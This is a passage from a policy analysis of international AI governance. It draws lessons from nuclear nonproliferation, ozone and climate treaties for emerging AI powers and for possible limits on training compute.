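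Who signs also matters. The presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed the Call, while foreign ministers represented Türkiye, Bahrain and the UAE. Some later WAICO members joined through diplomats in Beijing. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), an acting head of embassy signed for Vietnam and an ambassador for Iran. A foreign minister can legally commit a government, but may not have persuaded the ministries that would have to pay for testers or inspect data centres.

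A signature on a voluntary text is not evidence of what a government would do once compliance meant giving something up. None of the thirteen countries has yet had to turn away a data centre, cancel a training run or admit a foreign inspector because of any instrument in the table. Their choices are therefore better evidence about information sharing and testing, where the promises resemble what an agreement would require, than about limits on training, which none of the eight instruments includes.

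### Meetings planned for 2027

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a review of the UN's Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third, although the scientific panel's mandate lasts three years. Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Japan also wants to host a summit but has not announced a date, and Britain intends to use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards.

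The G20 may be the more informative test for the countries that stayed out of the Call. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia are members, as are the United States and China, and each will have to accept, amend or block whatever text Britain proposes. If that text requires testing before release, the negotiations will show whether the first four object to the requirement itself or only to how earlier groups presented it. Nigeria is not a G20 member, so its position will be easier to judge in New York.

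## Evidence from nuclear nonproliferation

Governments have given up little under the AI agreements they have signed so far. Nuclear treaties required larger sacrifices, and several emerging AI powers have had to decide whether to make them. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Argentina and Brazil took almost thirty years to join it, and South Africa dismantled nuclear weapons it had already built.

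### The treaty's bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they may use civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline.

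The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) counts 191 parties to the treaty. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, although Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

Specialists often compare AI with nuclear technology because both have civilian and military uses and both began with a few leading countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the obvious example of a treaty that most of the world joined on unequal terms. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

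The treaty's terms did not have to satisfy every country. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) models the treaty as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to pairs of rivals. A state gains z if it arms and its rival does not, and the weapons cost it c. Ignoring the chance of undetected cheating, it will join and comply if the reward for joining plus the penalty for staying out is at least z − c.

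Suppose the weapons cost 4, the reward for signing is worth 1 and the penalty for arming is 2. A state with 6 at stake in its rivalry would gain only 2 by arming, less than the combined 3 from the reward and the avoided penalty, so it signs. A state with 12 at stake would gain 8, so it needs a further 5 to sign, perhaps as a security guarantee. A state with 40 at stake would need so much that the treaty's founders prefer to leave it out and punish it.

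Verdier finds all three groups in the history of the treaty. Mexico and Senegal ratified quickly on the standard terms. South Korea needed a separate deal. When it tried to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and Brazil, Argentina and South Africa stayed out for decades.

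If the founders of the nonproliferation treaty had offered every country enough to satisfy the most reluctant one, they would have given all the others more than necessary. For the same reason, an AI agreement could combine a common text for most countries with separate deals on chips or model access for the few that could come close to a limit on training.

### India's refusal and its exemption

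India objected that the NPT permanently divided the world into countries that could have nuclear weapons and countries that could not. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use. Seven exporting countries, including both superpowers, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear sales.

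Miller (2014), in an MIT doctoral thesis, argues from archival documents that the Chinese and Indian nuclear tests made American officials fear a chain reaction of new nuclear states. The United States tightened its nonproliferation policy and began applying it to friends as well as enemies. In this case, a hold-out's growing capability led to stronger rules for later nuclear aspirants, but only because it alarmed the countries that wrote the rules.

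The United States still made exceptions. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, it needed Pakistan's help, and President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of Pakistan's nuclear programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being." The historian Hal Brands quotes him in his review in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). Kaplow (2015) observes that countries can nearly always choose whether to punish those that break the nonproliferation rules, so some violators escape.

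India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The United States imposed sanctions on both but lifted most of them within about three years. In 2005 it offered India civilian nuclear cooperation, and in September 2008 it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the rule that an importer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under IAEA inspection, continue its voluntary pause on testing and follow the group's export rules, but it kept its weapons.

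Supporters of India's exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules could say that it put more Indian reactors under inspection and brought a capable exporter into line with the group. Critics answered that India had obtained the civilian trade that other countries got only by giving up nuclear weapons. Both points are right, but the critics' matters more for AI, because a government that expects to become more valuable may decide to wait for better terms. Waiting still hurt India, whose nuclear industry was largely cut off from foreign fuel and equipment for 34 years.

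India won the exemption partly because it had a much larger market than Pakistan and was a potential partner against China. Washington refused Pakistan's request for a similar deal, even though Pakistan also had nuclear weapons. India has similar advantages in AI, which make it the emerging AI power best placed to insist on special terms.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil did the same in 1987. Enrichment can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb, and neither country had opened all its facilities to international inspectors. But each warned the other before its announcement, and their presidents then visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1991 the two governments created a joint inspection agency, ABACC, whose inspectors from each country check the other's facilities. A further agreement that year provided for IAEA inspections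 as well. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

Argentina and Brazil are good evidence for the optimistic hypothesis, since both became more open as they became more capable. Each had engineers who understood what they were inspecting, so the inspections were worth having. But their rivalry was mild compared with India and Pakistan's. Both countries had also recently returned to civilian rule, were short of money and wanted to trade with each other.

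Since 1997 the IAEA has asked countries to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit sites that a government has not declared. Most NPT members have accepted it, but Argentina and Brazil have not. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further obligations under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament.

Brazil also wants to protect its technology, much as Coe and Vaynman's work on inspections and secrets would predict. In 2004 it kept its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, behind screens during IAEA visits. Brazil and the agency then agreed on a procedure that let inspectors measure what went in and out without seeing the whole design. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on enrichment technology in 2011, it temporarily accepted membership of a regional inspection system in place of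 the protocol, which suited Argentina and Brazil.

An AI agreement could borrow two practices from nuclear nonproliferation. Inspectors might check how much computation a Brazilian data centre performs without reading its customers' files, and neighbouring countries might inspect each other's sites. Mutual inspection works best between countries with similar facilities, because each side has about as much to reveal as the other. It would be harder between India and Nigeria, whose facilities are less alike.

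### South Africa and the extension of 1995

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons by 1989, when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their dismantling. It joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. By the time of his order, Cuban troops had begun to leave Angola, which removed much of the military reason for the weapons. The government also wanted to end its isolation as apartheid collapsed.

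American pressure probably helped South Africa disarm. Verdier gives US diplomacy an important role, and Bell and colleagues (2023) include South Africa among the countries with which the United States made deals to keep their arsenals out of public view. Such a deal achieves less than disarmament, but the government would have found it harder to give up weapons that it had publicly tested and celebrated.

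The new democratic government soon had a chance to use the standing this gave it. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide how long to extend it. The nuclear-weapon states wanted to make it permanent. Indonesia and several other non-aligned countries preferred renewable 25-year terms, which would have let them keep pressing for disarmament. South Africa proposed a permanent extension accompanied by principles on disarmament and a stronger review every five years. The conference adopted a package along these lines without a vote, along with a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

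South Africa could make that proposal more persuasively than most countries could have, because it had built nuclear weapons and given them up, and its new leaders had credibility with non-aligned governments. No emerging AI power has a comparable record, because none has yet given up an AI capability that mattered to it.

The outcome was better for the treaty than for the countries that had wanted renewable terms, which lost their chance to refuse an extension. The promised test ban has not entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. Negotiators from Brazil or Indonesia may therefore insist on an expiry date in any AI agreement. Finke considers a fixed term that ends with a vote on extension, which is easy to verify and has good precedents. But AI developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its final months preparing to train larger models.

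### How rules create vetoes

Nuclear negotiators have often tried to include every state that mattered, and their rules have allowed some of those states to block the others.

| Forum or treaty | Decision rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Consensus | Exempted India in 2008 but has not admitted it as a member |
| Test-ban treaty, 1996 | All 44 named states must ratify | Not in force |
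| Talks on fissile material | 65 states must agree to begin | No negotiations since Pakistan began blocking them in 2009 |
| Prohibition treaty, 2017 | 50 states must ratify | In force since 2021 without any nuclear-armed state |
| NPT review conferences | Consensus by custom | No agreed outcome in 2015, 2022 or 2026 |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It names 44 states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations, and it cannot enter into force until all of them ratify. India objected to the list, which seemed designed to force India to join, and blocked the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

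The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specified countries ratify it. It still lacks ratification by nine of them: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. A treaty can still influence conduct without being in force. This one's international monitoring system already operates, and since 1998 only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon. If an AI agreement had a similar rule, such as requiring ratification by every country with more than a certain number of chips, the UAE and India could each block it from taking effect once they passed that number.

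Governments have also tried to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that bombs require. The Conference on Disarmament, the forum for these talks, works by consensus, so Pakistan has been able to block negotiations since 2009. It argues that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stockpile. Pakistan also points out that the 2008 exemption lets India import fuel for civilian reactors and save its own uranium for weapons. The exemption brought India partly into the nonproliferation system, but it gave Pakistan another reason to block a different agreement.

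The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons avoided vetoes by leaving out the nuclear powers. Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa were among the governments that promoted it, along with Austria and Ireland, and 122 countries voted for the text in 2017. South Africa, Nigeria and Indonesia have since ratified it. Brazil was one of the first to sign but had not ratified it eight years later. The treaty's first review conference closed in December with an agreed text, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

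Supporters hope the prohibition treaty will make nuclear weapons less acceptable, as earlier bans did for landmines. But it has not led any nuclear-armed state to give up a warhead. A treaty on superintelligence that Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa signed without the United States or China would probably have the same weakness.

### The statistics and the selection problem

The states that never wanted nuclear weapons were the most willing to sign the NPT, so the small number of nuclear-armed states does not prove that the treaty worked.

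Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and all of them join a treaty. Of the 20 that are interested, 4 join and 16 don't, and half of each group starts a weapons programme. Programmes then exist in 2 of the 84 member countries (2.4%) and 8 of the 16 non-members (50%). Non-members are 21 times as likely to start a programme, although the treaty changed no country's behaviour.

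CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why the real-world data are hard to interpret. Governments hide their intentions, so researchers cannot tell a treaty member that never wanted the bomb from one that the treaty restrained. Researchers often do not know when a secret programme began, and there are so few cases that reclassifying one or two can change a result. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

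In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce the selection problem. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year, then compared similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. The annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but does not think it settles the matter. Two countries may look alike in the data even if only one secretly wants the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Treating the treaty as worthless would be inconsistent with that evidence, but the size of its effect is much less certain than the two percentages suggest.

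Other researchers credit American threats more than the treaty. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014), Nicholas Miller, who also wrote the MIT thesis, uses a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He finds that countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade or defence have been less likely to start nuclear programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made sanctions against such programmes a credible threat. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

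Miller argues that sanctions look ineffective because the most vulnerable countries are deterred before anyone has to punish them. The countries that Washington punishes, such as Iraq and Iran, are mostly those with little to lose. Critics in a roundtable from H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic history, reply that Miller neglects the Soviet Union's part and the controls on suppliers that began in the same years. Since these changes came close together, it is hard to separate their effects statistically.

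Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) treats the Soviet Union as central to the regime. In their model, the superpowers must work together to coerce the few states that insist on having nuclear weapons, which is feasible only if most other states comply voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman support this with the record of the NPT negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

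Two reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald's forum question parts of this account. Leopoldo Nuti thinks the superpowers cooperated mainly because each could by then destroy the other and both wanted stability in Europe. Julia Macdonald asks whether China would cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union did. Her question matters for AI because, if Coe and Vaynman are right, a treaty needs both willing followers and two leaders that enforce it together. In that case, goodwill from India or Brazil could not replace cooperation between the United States and China.

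### The review conference and the Iran war

At their review conference in New York in April and May 2026, the NPT's members failed for the third conference in a row to agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards.

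Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied, and the United States did so in 2015 over the Middle East zone. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that these conferences should not focus on regional issues. Superpowers contributed to all three failures, which counts against blaming emerging powers for deadlock.

The five nuclear-weapon states also worked together in 2026 to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, despite disagreeing about much else. Brazil and South Africa joined four other countries in criticising the five for inflexibility. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the five and the war. But most members defeated an American attempt to delete support for the test-ban treaty, so countries without nuclear weapons still had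 some influence over the text.

The treaty remains in force, and its members will hold the next review in 2031. The greater danger may be the lesson governments take from the war. It showed that inspections would not protect a country from attack, while North Korea left the treaty, built the bomb and has escaped invasion. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, however, so Iran was not attacked for complying.

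Promises of sanctions relief have also lost credibility. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019), Miller points out that the United States backed the campaign that overthrew Libya's Muammar Qaddafi eight years after he gave up his weapons programmes, and that it reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 despite evidence that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal. Threats deter only governments that expect better treatment if they comply. An AI agreement would face the same problem. India already doubts American promises, as its request for assurances after the June cut-off shows.

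The UAE is a more encouraging precedent. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it agreed not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. It also accepted the Additional Protocol. South Korean companies then built four reactors that supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The UAE accepted a strict limit because it got a valuable civilian industry in return and could buy its fuel abroad.

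The UAE promised not to enrich uranium in its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, but it can ask to renegotiate if Washington gives another Middle Eastern country better terms. Saudi Arabia has long resisted giving up enrichment, and its crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would get a nuclear weapon if Iran did. American and Saudi officials announced in November 2025 that they had finished negotiating their own cooperation agreement. If Saudi Arabia gains the right to enrich, the UAE will have grounds to reopen its promise. Gulf governments would probably compare their terms just as closely in a deal that exchanged AI chips for limits on training.

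### Fissile material, chips and model weights

Chips are the part of AI most like fissile material. They are physical objects that only a few factories can make, and large numbers of them are hard to hide, so they are much easier to control than model weights.

| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | About 8 kg of plutonium for a bomb | Thousands for a large training run | One file, often around a terabyte |
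| Can a new holder copy it? | No | Only with an advanced factory | Yes, in minutes |
| Useful life | Thousands of years for plutonium | A few years | Until better models replace it |
| What inspectors can measure | Quantity and enrichment | Number, location and power use | Very little once copies spread |

The example of the Nuclear Suppliers Group suggests that export controls can work when the main suppliers cooperate. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that without a cartel to regulate sales, more suppliers enter the market and compete, which helps nuclear weapons spread. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whereas American chip controls target China, which is building its own chip industry. If Chinese companies began to export advanced chips in large numbers, Indonesia or Saudi Arabia could buy from them when Washington refused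 a sale.

Chips are short-lived, so buyers soon need replacements, which gives suppliers some leverage that uranium exporters lack. But nuclear facilities are easier to inspect than chips. Inspectors can take samples from an enrichment plant and tell whether it has made reactor fuel or bomb material. Identical chips can serve both permitted and prohibited uses, so AI inspectors would need records of what the chips computed.

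The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not changed enough since the 1970s to make the IAEA's accounting obsolete. But as algorithms improve, a fixed limit on training compute would allow steadily more capable models. Members of an AI treaty would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction could be vetoed.

The nuclear comparison fails most clearly for open weights. A terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and the sender keeps the original. South Africa could show inspectors that it had dismantled its six nuclear weapons, but no country could prove that it had deleted every copy of a model. An agreement covering open weights therefore has to take effect before they are released.

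Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that countries with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Power programmes give a country skills it could use to build weapons, but they also attract scrutiny and make sanctions more damaging. A Gulf data centre that depends on American operators and customers is similarly exposed to scrutiny and sanctions, but a cluster that India builds with its own chips for its own government would not be.

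A bigger difference is that nearly every government wants capable AI, while most never wanted nuclear weapons, which is why the superpowers had so few states to coerce. How many governments would resist a limit on training compute depends on where negotiators set it. A limit of 10^26 operations would not forbid anything an emerging AI power has already done. But the UAE has already exceeded 10^24 operations with Falcon 180B, and India has assigned one start-up enough chips to do the same, so a limit at that level would require the United States and China to win over or coerce countries that can already build what the treaty would forbid.

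## Evidence from ozone and climate negotiations

The ozone and climate negotiations resemble AI more closely than the nuclear ones do in one respect, because nearly every government wanted refrigerators and cheap energy, as nearly every government now wants AI. Finke thinks a limit on AI would share features with both nuclear and environmental agreements, since it would address a danger on the nuclear scale but could slow economic growth, as environmental rules can. China, India, Brazil and the Gulf states took part in both environmental negotiations, with very different results. Countries have almost stopped using the chemicals that destroy ozone, while carbon dioxide emissions are far higher than when the climate talks began.

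### The ozone treaty's delay, trade bans and fund

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to cut production and use of CFCs. Developing countries had caused little of the problem. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) reports that developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs.

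Article 5 of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) let developing countries delay each cut by ten years as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled chemicals per person a year. For China's 1.1 billion people, that limit came to 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of annual world production in the early 1970s. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four obeyed the treaty.

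Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced trade bans. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and later had to ban imports of products that contained CFCs. Members could exempt a non-member that met the treaty's limits and reported its data, so a country could avoid the bans without joining.

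China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* describes an argument among Chinese ministries. The chemical industry's ministry feared that newly built factories would close, and the State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to switch. The ministry in charge of refrigerator makers wanted to join because treaty members would stop buying Chinese refrigerators made with CFCs. The ministries eventually agreed that China would sign only if the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help, and China and India lobbied together for a fund.

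The members agreed in London in 1990 to create the fund. China accepted the amended treaty in June 1991 and India in June 1992, according to the Dutch government's list of parties to the *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Brazil and Indonesia also accepted it in 1992, Saudi Arabia in 1993, Nigeria in 2001 and the UAE in 2005.

India was the more reluctant of the two. Small, scattered businesses made up two-thirds of its CFC users, and officials did not know how to find them all. They also worried about depending on foreign companies for the replacement chemicals, and some Indian critics called the treaty green imperialism. Pfluger concludes that India joined to get the aid and avoid the trade bans, since hardly any group inside the country was asking it to join.

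The order of events suggests that the money offered in London mattered more than the threat of trade bans. The bans were in the 1987 text, but China and India joined only after the London meeting, both within two years of it. However, the export ban was due to start in 1993, so the threat was also becoming more serious as they decided.

The fund's design probably helped to reassure them. According to the Multilateral Fund (2025), developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. Under current rules, the fund can compensate factory owners for lost profit, support workers who lose their jobs and pay for patents. The treaty also states that developing countries' ability to comply depends on this help. A country that cannot meet its obligations because the help is inadequate can notify the secretariat, and other members may not start proceedings against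 it until they have met to discuss the problem. India has no comparable protection if the United States breaks its 2026 promise of continued access to AI models.

All 198 possible parties have joined the Montreal Protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The budgets listed by the Multilateral Fund for 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion, including some money carried over between periods. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* counts 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries.

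Progress was less smooth than these totals suggest. Down To Earth complained in *The phase continues* (1995) that India had expected $2 billion from the fund but received just over $10 million. Zhao and Ortolano report that some specialists thought rich countries had slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified. China became the largest producer, with about a third of world output in 1997. It missed its own targets for 1996 but met the treaty's first binding limit on CFCs in 1999.

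There was also cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every country should have stopped producing by 2010, had been rising for several years. Other researchers used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government inspected factories and the finding became public. The air now also contains more HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, than governments' reports can explain.

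### Why India and the Gulf states got the latest dates

Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) estimates that HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016. In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to bring HFCs under the treaty. They divided developing countries into two groups.

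| Group | Years used to set the baseline | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China and Brazil | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut in 2047 |

According to a July draft of the same briefing, the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the official reason for the latest dates was that some alternatives to HFCs worked less well in very hot countries, so manufacturers needed time to develop better ones. But Nigeria, which is also hot, accepted the earlier schedule.

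Bargaining also explains much of the Kigali outcome. The Hindu reports that North American, European and small island governments had proposed an HFC freeze for everyone in 2021, while India wanted 2031. Shortly before the Kigali meeting, India offered to move its dates forward if rich countries did more, according to Down To Earth's *The five baseline proposals submitted at the talks in Vienna*. NRDC's *2016s biggest climate win achieved* reports that India finally accepted 2028. India expected a huge increase in air conditioning, so it had more to lose from an early limit than most countries and more power to undermine the agreement by staying out.

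The concession kept these countries in the agreement without letting the others delay. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, and almost all had met their first targets. Worldwide production and use of hydrofluorocarbons peaked in 2023. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025* lists Saudi Arabia and Pakistan among that year's new parties, so the late schedule eventually attracted two countries that had held back.

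But the staggered baselines created a bad incentive, because a country that used more HFCs between 2024 and 2026 will get a higher limit for decades. According to a briefing from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group (EIA, 2026), the UAE's reported use was second only to China's among developing countries and more than 20% above that of India and Brazil combined. The UAE has far fewer people than either, but it is a hot, rich trading hub, so the figure does not prove that anyone inflated the baseline on purpose. The late group may get two more years if demand grows fast enough, according to a presentation by the treaty's technical panel (TEAP, 2024).

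Payments remain contentious even under this unusually successful treaty. The technical panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November the members agreed on $695 million, only $360 million of it new money. The fund's large unspent balance partly explains the low figure, but developing countries can reasonably doubt that support will grow with their obligations.

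### Rich and developing countries from Kyoto to Paris

The UN climate convention of 1992 also divided countries by wealth. It listed the industrialised countries and required them to take the lead in cutting emissions, and it required the richest of them to help pay for action elsewhere. In 1995 governments agreed that the next treaty would add no new commitments for developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, but set no limits for China, India or Brazil.

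The country lists in the 1992 climate convention soon became outdated, but they were very hard to change. Qatar, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and South Korea counted as developing countries under Kyoto, however rich they became. The Montreal Protocol had used a threshold based on each country's consumption of ozone-depleting substances per person, and its members created new country groups at Kigali to phase down HFCs. An AI agreement that sorted countries by their income or computing power in 2026 could be out of date within a few years.

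The exemption gave the United States a reason to stay out of the Kyoto Protocol. Five months before Kyoto, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without limiting those of developing countries in the same period. President Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment 69 to 27 in 2022. Developing countries had obligations under Kigali, and American chemical companies wanted to sell the replacement chemicals.

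Kyoto's critics also feared that factories would move to countries without targets. Peters, Minx and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the carbon dioxide emissions that rich countries effectively imported from developing ones through trade in goods rose from 0.4 billion tonnes in 1990 to 1.6 billion in 2008. The increase was larger than the cuts that industrialised countries had promised at Kyoto. But much of it would have happened without the treaty, as China joined the World Trade Organization and became a major exporter.

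In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), Aichele and Felbermayr tried to isolate the Kyoto Protocol's effect by comparing trade between countries with and without commitments. They found that a binding commitment increased the carbon contained in a country's imports from uncommitted countries by about 8%. Kyoto therefore seems to have moved some emissions abroad, though far less than the total flow of trade implies. AI training could move much faster than steelmaking, because a developer can rent an existing data centre instead of building a factory.

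Governments hoped to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol at Copenhagen in December 2009. By then China was the largest emitter. A month earlier, Brazil, South Africa, India and China had begun to coordinate their positions as the BASIC group. On the last evening, President Obama went to see the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, and found him with the leaders of the other three countries. The five leaders settled the main points of the final text without the European Union in the room.

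The Copenhagen Accord set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and invited countries to submit their own pledges. Rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. China and India accepted international discussion of their emissions reports, but only in a form that respected their sovereignty. Several governments that had been shut out, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected to the accord, so the conference took note of it instead of adopting it. About 140 countries later associated themselves with it.

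The Copenhagen climate talks offer evidence for both sides of the debate over emerging AI powers. Four rising economies had become strong enough to reject a treaty with binding limits on their emissions. They also put emissions pledges on an international record for the first time, though no climate agreement since 1992 had required them to.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 made this approach nearly universal. Each government sets its own target, known as a nationally determined contribution, and must submit a new one every five years. It must also report its progress, but the agreement does not legally require it to reach the target. American negotiators had "shall" changed to "should" in the sentence on rich countries' emissions targets, partly so that Obama could join without Senate approval.

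Developing countries also influenced the content. Third World Network's *Belem Climate Updates Nov 2025* (2025) reports that rich countries wanted national plans to cover only emissions, while a group of developing countries that includes India and Saudi Arabia wanted them to cover adaptation and aid too. The group prevailed, and all but a few countries joined the agreement, although the United States left for a second time in January 2026.

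Broad membership has come with some progress. UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), written for that year's conference, contrasts some pre-Paris projections of more than 4°C of warming with about 2.6°C if governments fully carry out their current plans. Cheap solar panels and batteries account for part of the improvement, and nobody can say exactly how much the Paris Agreement added. The plans are often late. By 18 November 2026, well over a year after the original deadline, 167 parties had submitted their latest ones.

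### The power to block

Saudi Arabia is the best-documented case of obstruction. Joanna Depledge, who had worked for the UN climate secretariat, described its methods in *Striving for No* (2008). Saudi negotiators raised procedural objections, disputed agendas and insisted that any progress on cutting emissions be matched by progress on compensating oil exporters. In 2018 Saudi Arabia joined the United States, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to let a climate conference "welcome" a major scientific report on 1.5°C of warming.

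Saudi Arabia's most useful victory in the climate talks may have come in the 1990s, when it and other oil exporters prevented governments from adopting a voting rule. The talks have worked by consensus ever since, which gives every government something close to a veto, including those that have never built any special influence. Saudi Arabia often speaks for the Arab Group, whose 22 members have quite different interests. Arab Reform Initiative's *A MENA Agenda for COP30* points out that they include vulnerable island and coastal states and countries at war.

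India used the same power at Glasgow in 2021. The draft going into the final session called for a "phase-out" of coal power without carbon capture. India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, asked to change this to "phase-down", and China supported him. Other governments complained but accepted the change because they would otherwise have lost the whole deal. India argued that singling out coal was unfair to poorer countries that relied on it, while richer ones continued to burn oil and gas.

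The softer wording had already appeared three days earlier in a joint declaration by the United States and China, in which China promised to "phase down" coal. The Glasgow decision was the first at these annual conferences to mention coal. The sentence India weakened would probably have had little direct effect on its power stations, so the episode is better evidence of India's ability to block than of the damage blocking does.

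The same countries behaved differently in the ozone talks. Saudi Arabia joined the 1990 amendment within three years and eventually accepted the Kigali Amendment. India joined both after first resisting them. Both governments accept limits on refrigerants but resist them on oil or coal. The voting rules, and what each country had to give up and got in return, help explain this difference, which cannot be explained by either government's general attitude to international rules.

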